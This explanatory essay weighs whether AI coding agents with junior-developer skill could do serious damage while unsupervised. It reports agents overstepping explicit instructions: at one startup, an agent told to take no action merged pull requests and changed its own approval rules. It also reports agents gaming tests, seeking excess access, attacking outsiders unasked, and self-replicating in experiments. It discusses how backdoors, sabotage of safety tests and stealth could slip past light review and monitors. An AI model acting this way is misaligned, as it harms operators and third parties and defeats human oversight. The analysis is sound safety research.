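# AI agents that do hours of software work unsupervised: why junior-developer ability is enough to raise safety concerns

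## What does it mean for an AI agent to do software work on its own?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal instead of answering a single question. People use agents for software more than for anything else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface. Agents can now finish programming tasks that take a person many hours, often with nobody watching. This has led to an argument in AI safety that an agent working against the people it serves could do serious damage even if it programmed no better than a junior developer. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly exactly what such an agent does, what it has access to and who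 checks it.

### From bug report to pull request

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer in Auckland complains to a web shop that her invoices show yesterday's date. A developer at the shop files the complaint as a bug report and assigns it to an agent.

An agent consists of a model, which can only take in and produce text, and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, passes back results and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness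 carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

For the invoice bug, the agent would probably make its calls in the order that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives for fixing a failing test. It runs the shop's automated tests and reads the errors. It then searches for the files that handle dates, reads them, finds a line that assumes London time, edits it and runs the tests again. If they still fail, the new error goes into the prompt and the loop continues. Each step depends on what the last one returned, and nobody wrote the sequence beforehand.

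The prompt grows with every call, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long task brings the prompt near that limit, the harness replaces the record so far with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can then be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

When the tests pass, the agent saves its edits on a branch, a parallel version of the code, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone normally reviews before merging it into the main version. The developer may have done nothing since assigning the bug. GitHub, the platform where many developers keep their code, has a built-in agent of this kind. Its documentation, *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, describes the agent as working in the background "just like a human developer".

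The harm an agent could do depends heavily on its permissions, meaning what it is technically able to read, change, run or delete. GitHub lets its cloud agent write to only one branch, restricts its internet access, and doesn't let it approve or merge its own pull request. Claude Code can do much more on a developer's own computer, because it can run any command the developer could, subject to whatever approvals the developer has set. Some of those commands have lasting effects. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can restore the old version, but Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for remote databases or live services. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs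 configuring.

An agent's permissions can allow actions that its instructions forbid. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers and many agent sessions. In August 2026, one agent was explicitly told to research a question, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The account the agent used had permission to merge, so nothing stopped it. Of 45 standing corrections the team later wrote for its agents, 35 existed only as text, with no technical mechanism to enforce them.

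### The junior developer as a yardstick

An agent has junior-level ability if it can finish a well-specified software task without step-by-step help, as a new hire would. This is a minimum, and an agent may be much more capable.

A junior developer works much like the agent. The new hire takes a bug from the team's list, reads the code around it, asks a colleague if the report is unclear, writes a fix on a branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request. New hires can usually read most of the code and change anything on their own branch, but a colleague has to approve the change before it reaches customers. They tend to get passwords to the live systems later, if at all. Bashi AI built a similar approval rule into its settings, which required every change to the main version to have a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's.

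Agents have mostly done junior work, at least until recently. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular Python projects up to November 2025. Most were for repetitive, well-structured tasks. Maintainers merged about 77% of the pull requests, ranging from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex. The merged changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or less often. The agents ran on models that are now at least a year old.

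An agent gets its permissions from whoever starts it, whereas a junior developer usually gains permissions as their skill and their colleagues' trust grow. At Bashi AI, the agents worked through the technical lead's account, which could approve and merge changes and alter the approval rules. Manji found that agent sessions had made every change to those rules that appears in the saved transcripts. An agent with a junior's skill and a technical lead's access has no close human equivalent, and the ease of setting up this combination matters for the argument about damage.

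The standard for human developers is also less strict than it sounds. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that reviews of human code tend to be light, with few reviewers, brief discussion and quick approval. Such review is tolerable when the author is a well-meaning colleague who sometimes makes mistakes, but it was never much of a defence against an author who means harm.

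### Four causes of harm

Suppose the invoice fix goes wrong. It could do so for quite different reasons:

- The agent makes an honest mistake. It tries to do what the developer wants and fails, correcting the date in Auckland and breaking it in Los Angeles.
- The agent engages in reward hacking: it gets a good score by exploiting flaws in how people or programs check the work, instead of doing the work. It makes the failing test pass by writing in the one date that the test expects, and the bug stays where it was.
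- The agent has misaligned goals, meaning that it knowingly acts against what the developer or user wants. It repairs the date and, in the same change, gives itself access that nobody asked it to have.
- Somebody misuses or hijacks the agent. A user may order it to do harm, or an outsider may hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as the bug report itself. The second trick is known as prompt injection, and GitHub filters hidden text out of bug reports to guard against it.

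The argument about junior-level ability is mainly about reward hacking and misaligned goals. Honest mistakes can do serious harm, and agents have deleted people's data by accident, but tests, backups and code review exist to catch mistakes, and an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to evade them. An agent that is after something other than what the developer wants has a reason to evade those checks, and it may behave well only where someone is likely to look. In misuse and hijacking, the bad intention comes from a person, so much of the remedy is to control who can give the agent orders.

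*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, sorts harms into failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. It defines a failure as any case where the agent misses its objective or reaches it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. This category doesn't distinguish the agent that breaks a date by accident from the agent that fakes the repair.

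In practice the causes are hard to tell apart, and two of them overlap. An agent that games a test while acknowledging in its written reasoning that the user would object is both reward hacking and misaligned in the sense above. Often the cause can't be determined from the record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. It may have been careless, or it may have taken the quickest way to finish the task. The action alone would look the same if the agent had wanted the extra power. Anthropic also graded flagged sessions by how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action, which helps identify misuse by the user but doesn't separate the other causes.

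### Who checks, and when

The closest form of oversight is approval of each action. The harness waits for a person to agree before it makes an edit or runs a command, so the person can prevent harm. But people tire of the prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic, which also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had clicked through fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. But even if the testers had refused three times as often, most of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

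A looser arrangement lets the agent run while a person remains able to interrupt it. Users tend to move towards this as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newcomers to Claude Code approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one user message. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are watching actively. Some surely are, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment, and we can't tell from the data how many of the uninterrupted turns were watched.

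The work can also be reviewed at the end, usually as a pull request. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked GitHub's agent for the change, so someone else has to approve it. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 agent pull requests in public projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review and a further 23% had reviews only from other AI systems, so 84% had no human reviewer on record. Some of these may still have been read by a person, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. In projects with both agent and human authors, about 70% of agent pull requests and 69% of human ones had no human reviewer on record, which suggests that these projects extended to agents a habit of trust they had already formed with human contributors.

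Even a recorded approval may not mean that a person made the decision. After Bashi AI tightened its rules in October 2026, all 263 changes that its staff and agents merged into the main version had an approval from a second account. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji says that some of those approvals passed on a human decision and others did not, and that no record shows which.

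In automated monitoring, a second program checks the agent's work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, reviews most actions before they happen. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had put to its human testers. Programs can also do the final review. Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's own AI reviewer can count towards the number of approvals a project requires, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call it closed-loop review when AI both writes and reviews a change, whether or not a human also reviews it. A monitor works faster and more cheaply than any person can, but it can share the agent's weaknesses. Shavit and colleagues pointed out early on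 that a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor reading the same text.

The last possibility is no oversight at all, where neither a person nor a program checks the agent's actions or the result. This happens, for instance, when an agent can merge its own change and the change goes live without anyone reading it. A session without permission prompts can still have oversight. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission checks, but the developer may be watching or may read the pull request afterwards.

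### Three lengths of time

A report that an agent "worked for eight hours" can mean that a person would need eight hours for the task, that the agent ran for eight hours, or that nobody checked on it for eight hours. These times can differ widely. Suppose a task would take a skilled person eight hours. A developer gives it to an agent at six in the evening, the agent finishes at seven, and the developer reads the result at nine the next morning.

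The eight hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task. Researchers use the same scale to measure an agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A single success does not give this agent an eight-hour horizon. It would have to succeed at about half of all tasks of that length, which evaluators estimate from its results on many tasks. The agent's run time, which is how long it works by the clock, was one hour. People often confuse time horizon with run time. Anthropic has explained that the horizon of nearly five hours that the research organisation METR estimated for one Claude model measures how difficult the task is for a human, not how long the model runs. GitHub's cloud agent can run for at most 59 minutes per session, but there is no fixed cap on how many hours of human work a session can contain.

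Unattended time is how long an agent can act before a person looks at what it is doing. In the example, it is fifteen hours. The agent worked for only the first hour, but anything it started, such as a program left running or a change already live, had fourteen more hours to take effect before anyone could notice. Some companies plan for unattended time. According to Anthropic, its customer Nuro, a self-driving company, has agents run research overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. If the developer had stayed at her desk and watched, the unattended time would have been close to zero, even though the task and the one-hour run time would have been the same.

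## Why might a junior developer's ability be enough to do serious damage?

An agent that works through a developer's account overnight could do harm by morning without being especially clever. The argument about junior-level ability turns this observation into four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent can finish software tasks that take a skilled person several hours.
2. It has roughly the permissions of a developer.
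3. Nobody checks what it does in time to prevent or undo the harm.
4. In some situations it knowingly acts against the wishes of its principals, the people it works for.
5. Therefore, it could do serious damage.

Damage can reasonably be called serious if the organisation running the agent can't easily undo it, or if it falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk. By that standard, a shop that loses a year of orders has suffered serious damage. The argument for concern doesn't depend on harm anywhere close to human extinction.

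The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these premises alone. An agent with this ability, these permissions and this much time must also be able to do something seriously harmful, and the premises must all be true of the same session. Suppose one session in a hundred gives an agent wide permissions, and an agent misbehaves in one session in a thousand. Both could happen together in anywhere from zero to one in a thousand sessions, depending on whether agents misbehave mostly in sandboxes or mostly where they have wide permissions.

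Tests on tasks of known length and records of real work both bear on the first premise. The premise would be false if agents succeeded only where a program can score the result and failed in ordinary codebases. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged most of the agents' pull requests, which is evidence against that possibility, though the changes were mainly routine.

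Whether the second premise holds depends on which accounts a company's agents run under and what those accounts can change. Agents at Bashi AI worked through the technical lead's account, while GitHub's cloud agent can write to only one branch. The premise is therefore true of only some workplaces, and a company can make it false for itself by restricting its agents' access, with some loss of convenience.

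To test the third premise, which is about timing, researchers would compare how soon a harmful action takes effect with how soon a person or a monitor notices it. A monitor that stopped nearly all harmful actions before they took effect would disprove the premise. Anthropic's classifier stopped most of the commands in one test, but those were plainly dangerous, and a subtle flaw in a pull request is harder to recognise.

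The fourth premise is the hardest to settle, because researchers can rarely tell from an action alone what caused it, and an agent may behave better when it detects a test. Even if researchers watch 1,000 sessions and see no misbehaviour, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 3,000 cases in a million similar sessions. If the premise is false, agents could still do serious damage by mistake, but ordinary safeguards would protect against it much better.

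### How an AI junior differs from a human one

A company can also hire a dishonest human junior developer, give him too much access and fail to check his work. Companies have coped with such people for decades, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think an AI is different.

The most obvious reason is that a company can start a hundred copies of an agent in minutes, whereas it hires only one junior developer to fill a vacancy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that people can duplicate artificial systems far more easily than brains. With enough copies running, even rare behaviour happens often. If an agent does something harmful in one session out of 100,000, a developer who starts ten sessions a day would see this about once every 27 years on average, but across a million sessions a day it would happen about ten times a day.

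Copies also have the same flaws. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives an exact duplicate with no variation. Human juniors have different weaknesses, so they seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful today. If the chances are independent, the expected number of incidents is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. If a single trigger sets off either all the copies or none, the expected number is still one, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 act at once. A company with backups and a few alert reviewers can deal with one bad change, but it may not be able to deal with a thousand. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, because each works from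 a different prompt and a model's output is partly random.

If the same model writes and reviews the code, the same flaw can also weaken the review. One advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds the flaw can correct it in all of them.

Speed can also make an agent more dangerous than a human junior of the same ability. A human junior produces code at about the rate a colleague can read it. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) imagined an AI research assistant that does four hours of human work almost instantly. To speed up a researcher thirtyfold, it would have to produce 360 hours of work in a twelve-hour day, or 90 pieces of four hours each. The researcher would have eight minutes to read each piece and assign the next. The same arithmetic applies to pull requests, so someone who wants the full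 benefit of a fast agent can't read everything it produces.

A human junior also has a career to lose. His employer can dismiss him, former colleagues can warn the next company, and in bad cases a court can convict him. An agent has no salary or reputation at stake. Its developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but nobody knows whether that prospect restrains an agent as the threat of dismissal restrains a person. Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that penalising a model for a failed attempt to seize control would probably make it more patient and its behaviour harder to understand. Employers can partly make up for this lost leverage by testing a model thousands of times before using it and recording every action it takes, which no human employee would tolerate.

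Finally, some agents at AI companies help build the next models. They may write code that trains their successors, or the tests used to decide whether those successors are safe to release. A flaw in that code or those tests can remain after the agent that introduced it has been replaced.

### Older arguments put the danger at higher ability

The best-known arguments about dangerous AI concern systems far more capable than a junior developer. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. It has six premises and ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. One premise is that such systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put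 the chance of the whole sequence happening by 2070 at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. His argument doesn't cover an agent at the level of a junior developer, because such an agent doesn't outperform the best humans at programming.

Carlsmith distinguishes the passive damage of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown from the damage done by a power-seeking agent that works against the people trying to stop it. Much of what a junior-level agent could do falls between the two. The agent acts on purpose, but the deleted database or the flawed code stays as it is until someone deals with it.

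Cotra describes an invented company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on human feedback until it can do science by itself. Magma then sets many copies to work on research and development. People gradually lose track of what the copies are doing, and the copies seize control. Cotra assumes that companies race ahead, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. The story includes many copies and deliberate deception, but it depends on every copy being a first-rate scientist.

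Cotra treats the kind of damage a junior-level agent might do as a side issue in her essay. She lists deleting a whole codebase among the "day-to-day" problems that ordinary training and obvious safety measures seem able to solve, because a company has to solve them before it can sell the model. This has proved only partly true. Companies do sell coding agents, but some agents still overstep clear instructions, as happened at Bashi AI.

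Barnett and Gillen, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focus on AI that can carry out large scientific projects, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. They argue that an AI must pursue outcomes and learn new things as it goes to overcome the unforeseeable obstacles in such work, and that current training specifies its goals too loosely to make that safe. They explicitly exempt simpler work, saying that AI can "easily" be both safe and capable of writing relatively simple code, because such code lacks the features that make scientific projects dangerous.

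This is the most direct disagreement with the junior-level argument in the older literature, but Barnett and Gillen qualify it. They deny that their four-hour research assistant would be safe, because to be useful it would have to keep skills and knowledge from one task to the next, and it could then plan over much longer than four hours. Today's coding agents fall between their two cases. A task that takes a person a day in an unfamiliar codebase is harder than writing relatively simple code and much easier than curing cancer. Users also already keep files of notes and rules that agents read at the start of each session, which carry some knowledge from one task to the next.

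All these writers were asking when AI could overpower humanity, not when it could do serious damage. Someone can therefore accept the junior-level argument and reject all three of theirs. Evidence for the junior-level argument also isn't evidence that a takeover is near.

Work on autonomous replication moved the discussion towards more ordinary skills. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, whose team at the Alignment Research Center later became METR, tested agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined this as the ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve copies of oneself on new machines, and change approach when a strategy fails, all without help. None of these requires scientific brilliance, and a competent administrator with some business sense could do most of them.

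The agents of the time were not close to surviving in the real world. The team built four, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave them twelve tasks that the team considered easier than that. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One that had to research a particular person researched someone else with the same name. But Kinniment and colleagues also explained why modest ability could matter. If an AI could spread outside human control, thousands or millions of copies might operate for years, and at that scale even "low-tech" crimes such as blackmail could cause significant harm.

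### Five kinds of damage, ranked by the ability they need

Whether junior-level ability is enough depends on the kind of damage. The table puts the least demanding kind first.

| Kind of damage | Skill required | Stealth or strategy required | Within reach of junior-level ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Running a command | None | Yes |
| Flawed or backdoored code | Ordinary programming | Little where review is light | Yes |
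| Compromised third parties | Ordinary programming if outsiders install the code; security skills for a direct attack | Some | By the first route |
| Corrupted AI research | Ordinary programming to spoil a result; deep knowledge of AI training to steer a programme | Little for spoiling, a great deal for steering | Spoiling only |
| Agents sustaining themselves | Security, system administration, earning money | A great deal | Probably not |

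An AI agent can destroy a company's data with less skill than a junior developer has. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent sceptics about AI catastrophe, acknowledge in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) that poorly supervised coding agents have deleted companies' live databases. The agent doesn't need to hide, because the data is gone before anyone can react. The harm depends mostly on backups. An agent that deletes a database by accident will usually leave the backups intact, but one that set out to destroy the data could delete them too if its permissions allowed.

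Flawed code is also easy to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a dataset covering open-source developers who agreed to have a tool log their work with agents. Some of these developers practised "vibe coding", which means telling the agent what to do without supervising it or reviewing the code. Their changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. These developers volunteered, so the figure may not be typical. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents' merged changes introduced bugs no more often than human ones. A likely reason for the difference is that maintainers had already screened the merged changes.

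A misaligned agent could go further and write a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. This takes no more skill than writing the feature around it. Getting it past a careful reviewer is harder, but most of the agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had no recorded human review. A backdoor does no damage until someone uses it. To use it later, the agent would need a plan that carried over from one session to the next, which junior-level ability doesn't guarantee. But an outsider who found the backdoor could use it even if the agent had no such plan.

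An agent can harm third parties in two ways. If other companies install the software it works on, they also install the flaws in that software, and this requires nothing beyond the previous kind of damage. The agent could also attack an outside organisation directly, but that takes security skills that most junior developers lack.

Recent incidents show agents attempting such attacks without permission. In December 2025, the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI) had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That was no longer true by the following autumn. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model,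 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes such actions in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These models are much better at hacking than a junior developer, and AISI was testing them on that skill. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that some agents will attack outsiders unasked, but weak evidence that a junior-level agent could succeed.

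An AI agent needs much less ability to spoil AI research than to steer it. It can spoil a result by gaming a test and reporting success, and researchers may build on that result for months. To steer a research programme, it would have to know which findings would lead to which kind of successor, keep to one purpose over many sessions and deceive specialists. Barnett and Gillen describe steering tactics, such as making research that threatens the AI look unpromising, but they have in mind an AI that can do novel science.

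Spoiling may still be the most consequential thing a junior-level agent could do. A bug in a safety test could let an AI company release a model that should have failed, and that model might run in millions of sessions, whereas a bug in a web shop affects the shop and its customers. An agent could cause this harm without aiming to, just by pursuing a good score on its task.

Agents that sustain themselves outside anyone's control need the most ability, and the evidence on whether models have it has changed quickly. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported that some of the necessary skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. The best models could often obtain money and computing power, but they struggled to install copies of themselves on new machines and to keep access to those machines.

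A few months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. The Anthropic and OpenAI models copied a freely available model, because they had no access to their own weights. In a separate demonstration, a small open model copied itself from one machine to the next across three targets in under three hours, with no human help after the first prompt.

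These results don't show that agents could survive outside a test. Air and colleagues gave each target a single easy flaw and no defences, and they measured whether models could replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. An escaped agent would also have to keep buying or stealing computing power while the machines' owners tried to remove it. Hintze argues that people would easily detect a current large model spreading covertly, because it needs so much storage and computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. His argument applies less to the small model in the demonstration, which can run on a single graphics processor.

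Staying hidden is probably the main obstacle. In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, the security company Sophos doubts that agents are good at it, because models have no public body of writing on stealth to learn from and nothing in training on coding tasks rewards an agent for not getting caught. The second reason seems too strong. Reward hacking earns a reward only when the check misses it, so training with flawed checks does reward a modest kind of concealment. Still, hiding a faked result from a grading program is much easier than hiding a running model from the owner of the server. Sophos also describes an attacker who used a dozen agents to look for ways around security software and did weeks of work in days, though a person supplied the strategy.

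### The sceptics' case

A natural objection is that companies often survive bad junior hires. They start new people on small tasks and extend trust slowly, so an incompetent or dishonest hire rarely gets the chance to ruin the company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to treat AI the same way. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail those earlier tests.

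That works well against an agent that is bad at its job, but less well against one that behaves properly only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. A more practical difficulty is that an agent may inherit its access from whoever starts it, as at Bashi AI, without having to earn it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the deleted databases "man bites dog" stories, which make the news because they are so unusual. They may be right about the databases, but they also describe the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work as one of the most critical gaps in our knowledge. Without that data, nobody can say how unusual such use is.

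The sceptics can also say that most damage is reversible. Developers can restore an earlier version of the code, and a well-run company can restore its data. Narayanan and Kapoor want to design systems so that people can reverse an agent's actions, and to give each agent only the access its task requires. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they go further and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their precedent is the computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself through networks. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with better software, quicker repairs and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, without restricting access to computers.

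But recovery can begin only once somebody notices the damage, and some losses are permanent. A company can't make a stolen customer list secret again, for example. The worm precedent also supports the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor are resisting. By their own account, 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those teenagers did serious damage with modest skills and a program that copied itself. Society recovered, but businesses lost money in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that something similar could happen again, with schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at risk.

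A third objection is that agents still have poor judgement. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In their essay on software engineers, they cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They infer that people remain the bottleneck because they still decide what to build and answer for the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), add that greater capability doesn't automatically bring greater reliability. They treat the severity of an agent's failures as separate from its consistency and its ability to cope with unusual conditions.

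Poor judgement makes the more demanding kinds of damage less likely. An agent that loses track of its purpose can't steer a research programme or evade a determined security team for months. But poor judgement doesn't prevent simpler kinds of damage, since deleting a database takes much less judgement than designing one. It can even increase the risk, because the agent may not recognise that an action is irreversible. Human decisions slow the release of bad code only where someone examines the code before it goes out.

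Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest objection is that catastrophic misalignment is "speculative", by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but further observation could tell us. This fairly describes the takeover scenarios in Cotra and Carlsmith, but not the narrower claim that agents sometimes act against their principals' wishes and could do serious damage when they do. AISI has already observed agents taking unsanctioned action against real organisations, so what remains unknown is how often this happens and how much damage it does.

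The two sides disagree less about remedies than it may appear. After OpenAI's agents broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026, the security company Recorded Future published an analysis titled *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Someone who accepts the junior-level argument could agree, because two of its four premises, on permissions and on checking, are about how people govern agents. The two sides still disagree about whether companies will tighten that governance without outside pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about most of the improvement, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They also acknowledge that in industries from meatpacking to steamboats, companies neglected safety when the harm fell on others, until regulation stopped them. A company has a strong reason to improve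 if an agent damages its own data, but much less reason if the damage falls on outsiders.

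## At what level of ability do AI companies say the risk rises?

Leading AI companies have written their own safety frameworks, which list thresholds, or levels of ability that make serious harm more likely, and the extra precautions each one requires. Several thresholds describe a kind of employee, and one of them was an entry-level researcher. The frameworks therefore show how seriously the companies take the argument about junior-level ability.

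The companies' thresholds are only a partial guide to the risk, because they concern much worse harms than a lost database. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers harms such as the destabilisation of global systems. A model that a company reports as below every threshold may therefore still be able to ruin an online shop.

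### Thresholds in the form of a job

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability that Kinniment and colleagues tested. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, after concluding that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't require its next tier of safeguards. In the same update it added a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI progress.

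In March 2025 Anthropic split this into two thresholds and named the entry-level one AI R&D-4. Two months later it said the main danger at AI R&D-4 was "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems, which generally didn't depend on anyone stealing the model. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

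In 2025, a leading AI company held that the ability to do an entry-level job was enough to require a formal case about misalignment. This supports the argument that junior-level ability is enough to raise safety concerns, with two reservations. The model had to be able to do the whole job, and the job was at an AI company, where sabotage could affect later models.

OpenAI compares the model to a more senior employee, and its main worry is speed. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this as a sign that AI may be starting to accelerate its own development, and requires stronger security controls. Its higher threshold, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. A model meets it by being a superhuman research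 scientist, or by cutting the time between model generations, for several months, to a fifth of what it was in 2024. At this level OpenAI worries about control as well as speed, because new risks could appear faster than its staff could find and reduce them.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework dealt separately with models that might secretly undermine human control.

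A job is a convenient yardstick because it remains useful after any particular test goes out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped committing to tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often and fixed ones might miss new risks. But managers have always had a rough idea of what a new hire can do. A job also requires many skills at once, so a model can't reach the threshold just by doing well on exam questions. However, no test directly measures whether a model could do a job.

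### The thresholds in late 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 didn't cross AI R&D-4, the threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level researcher threshold.

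Anthropic's new threshold for research is much higher, so it is partly fair to say that Anthropic moved a line it was about to cross, as the timing suggests. But Anthropic also set a separate threshold for sabotage, which isn't defined by the ability to do a particular job. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. The reasoning is close to the junior-level argument, since the ability required is only moderate and much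 of the danger comes from trust and access.

A model would now cross Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" in which AI progress runs at twice its normal pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. If this normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, which would normally take two. Doubling each researcher's productivity might speed up progress by much less, because research also depends on things such as computing power.

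Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. The threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed flat because other sources of progress were slowing.

| Threshold | Main worry | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: does the work of an entry-level researcher | Misalignment | A written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals |
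| Anthropic, 2026: relied on, wide access, moderate capacity for subterfuge | Misalignment | Regular public reports on abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk |
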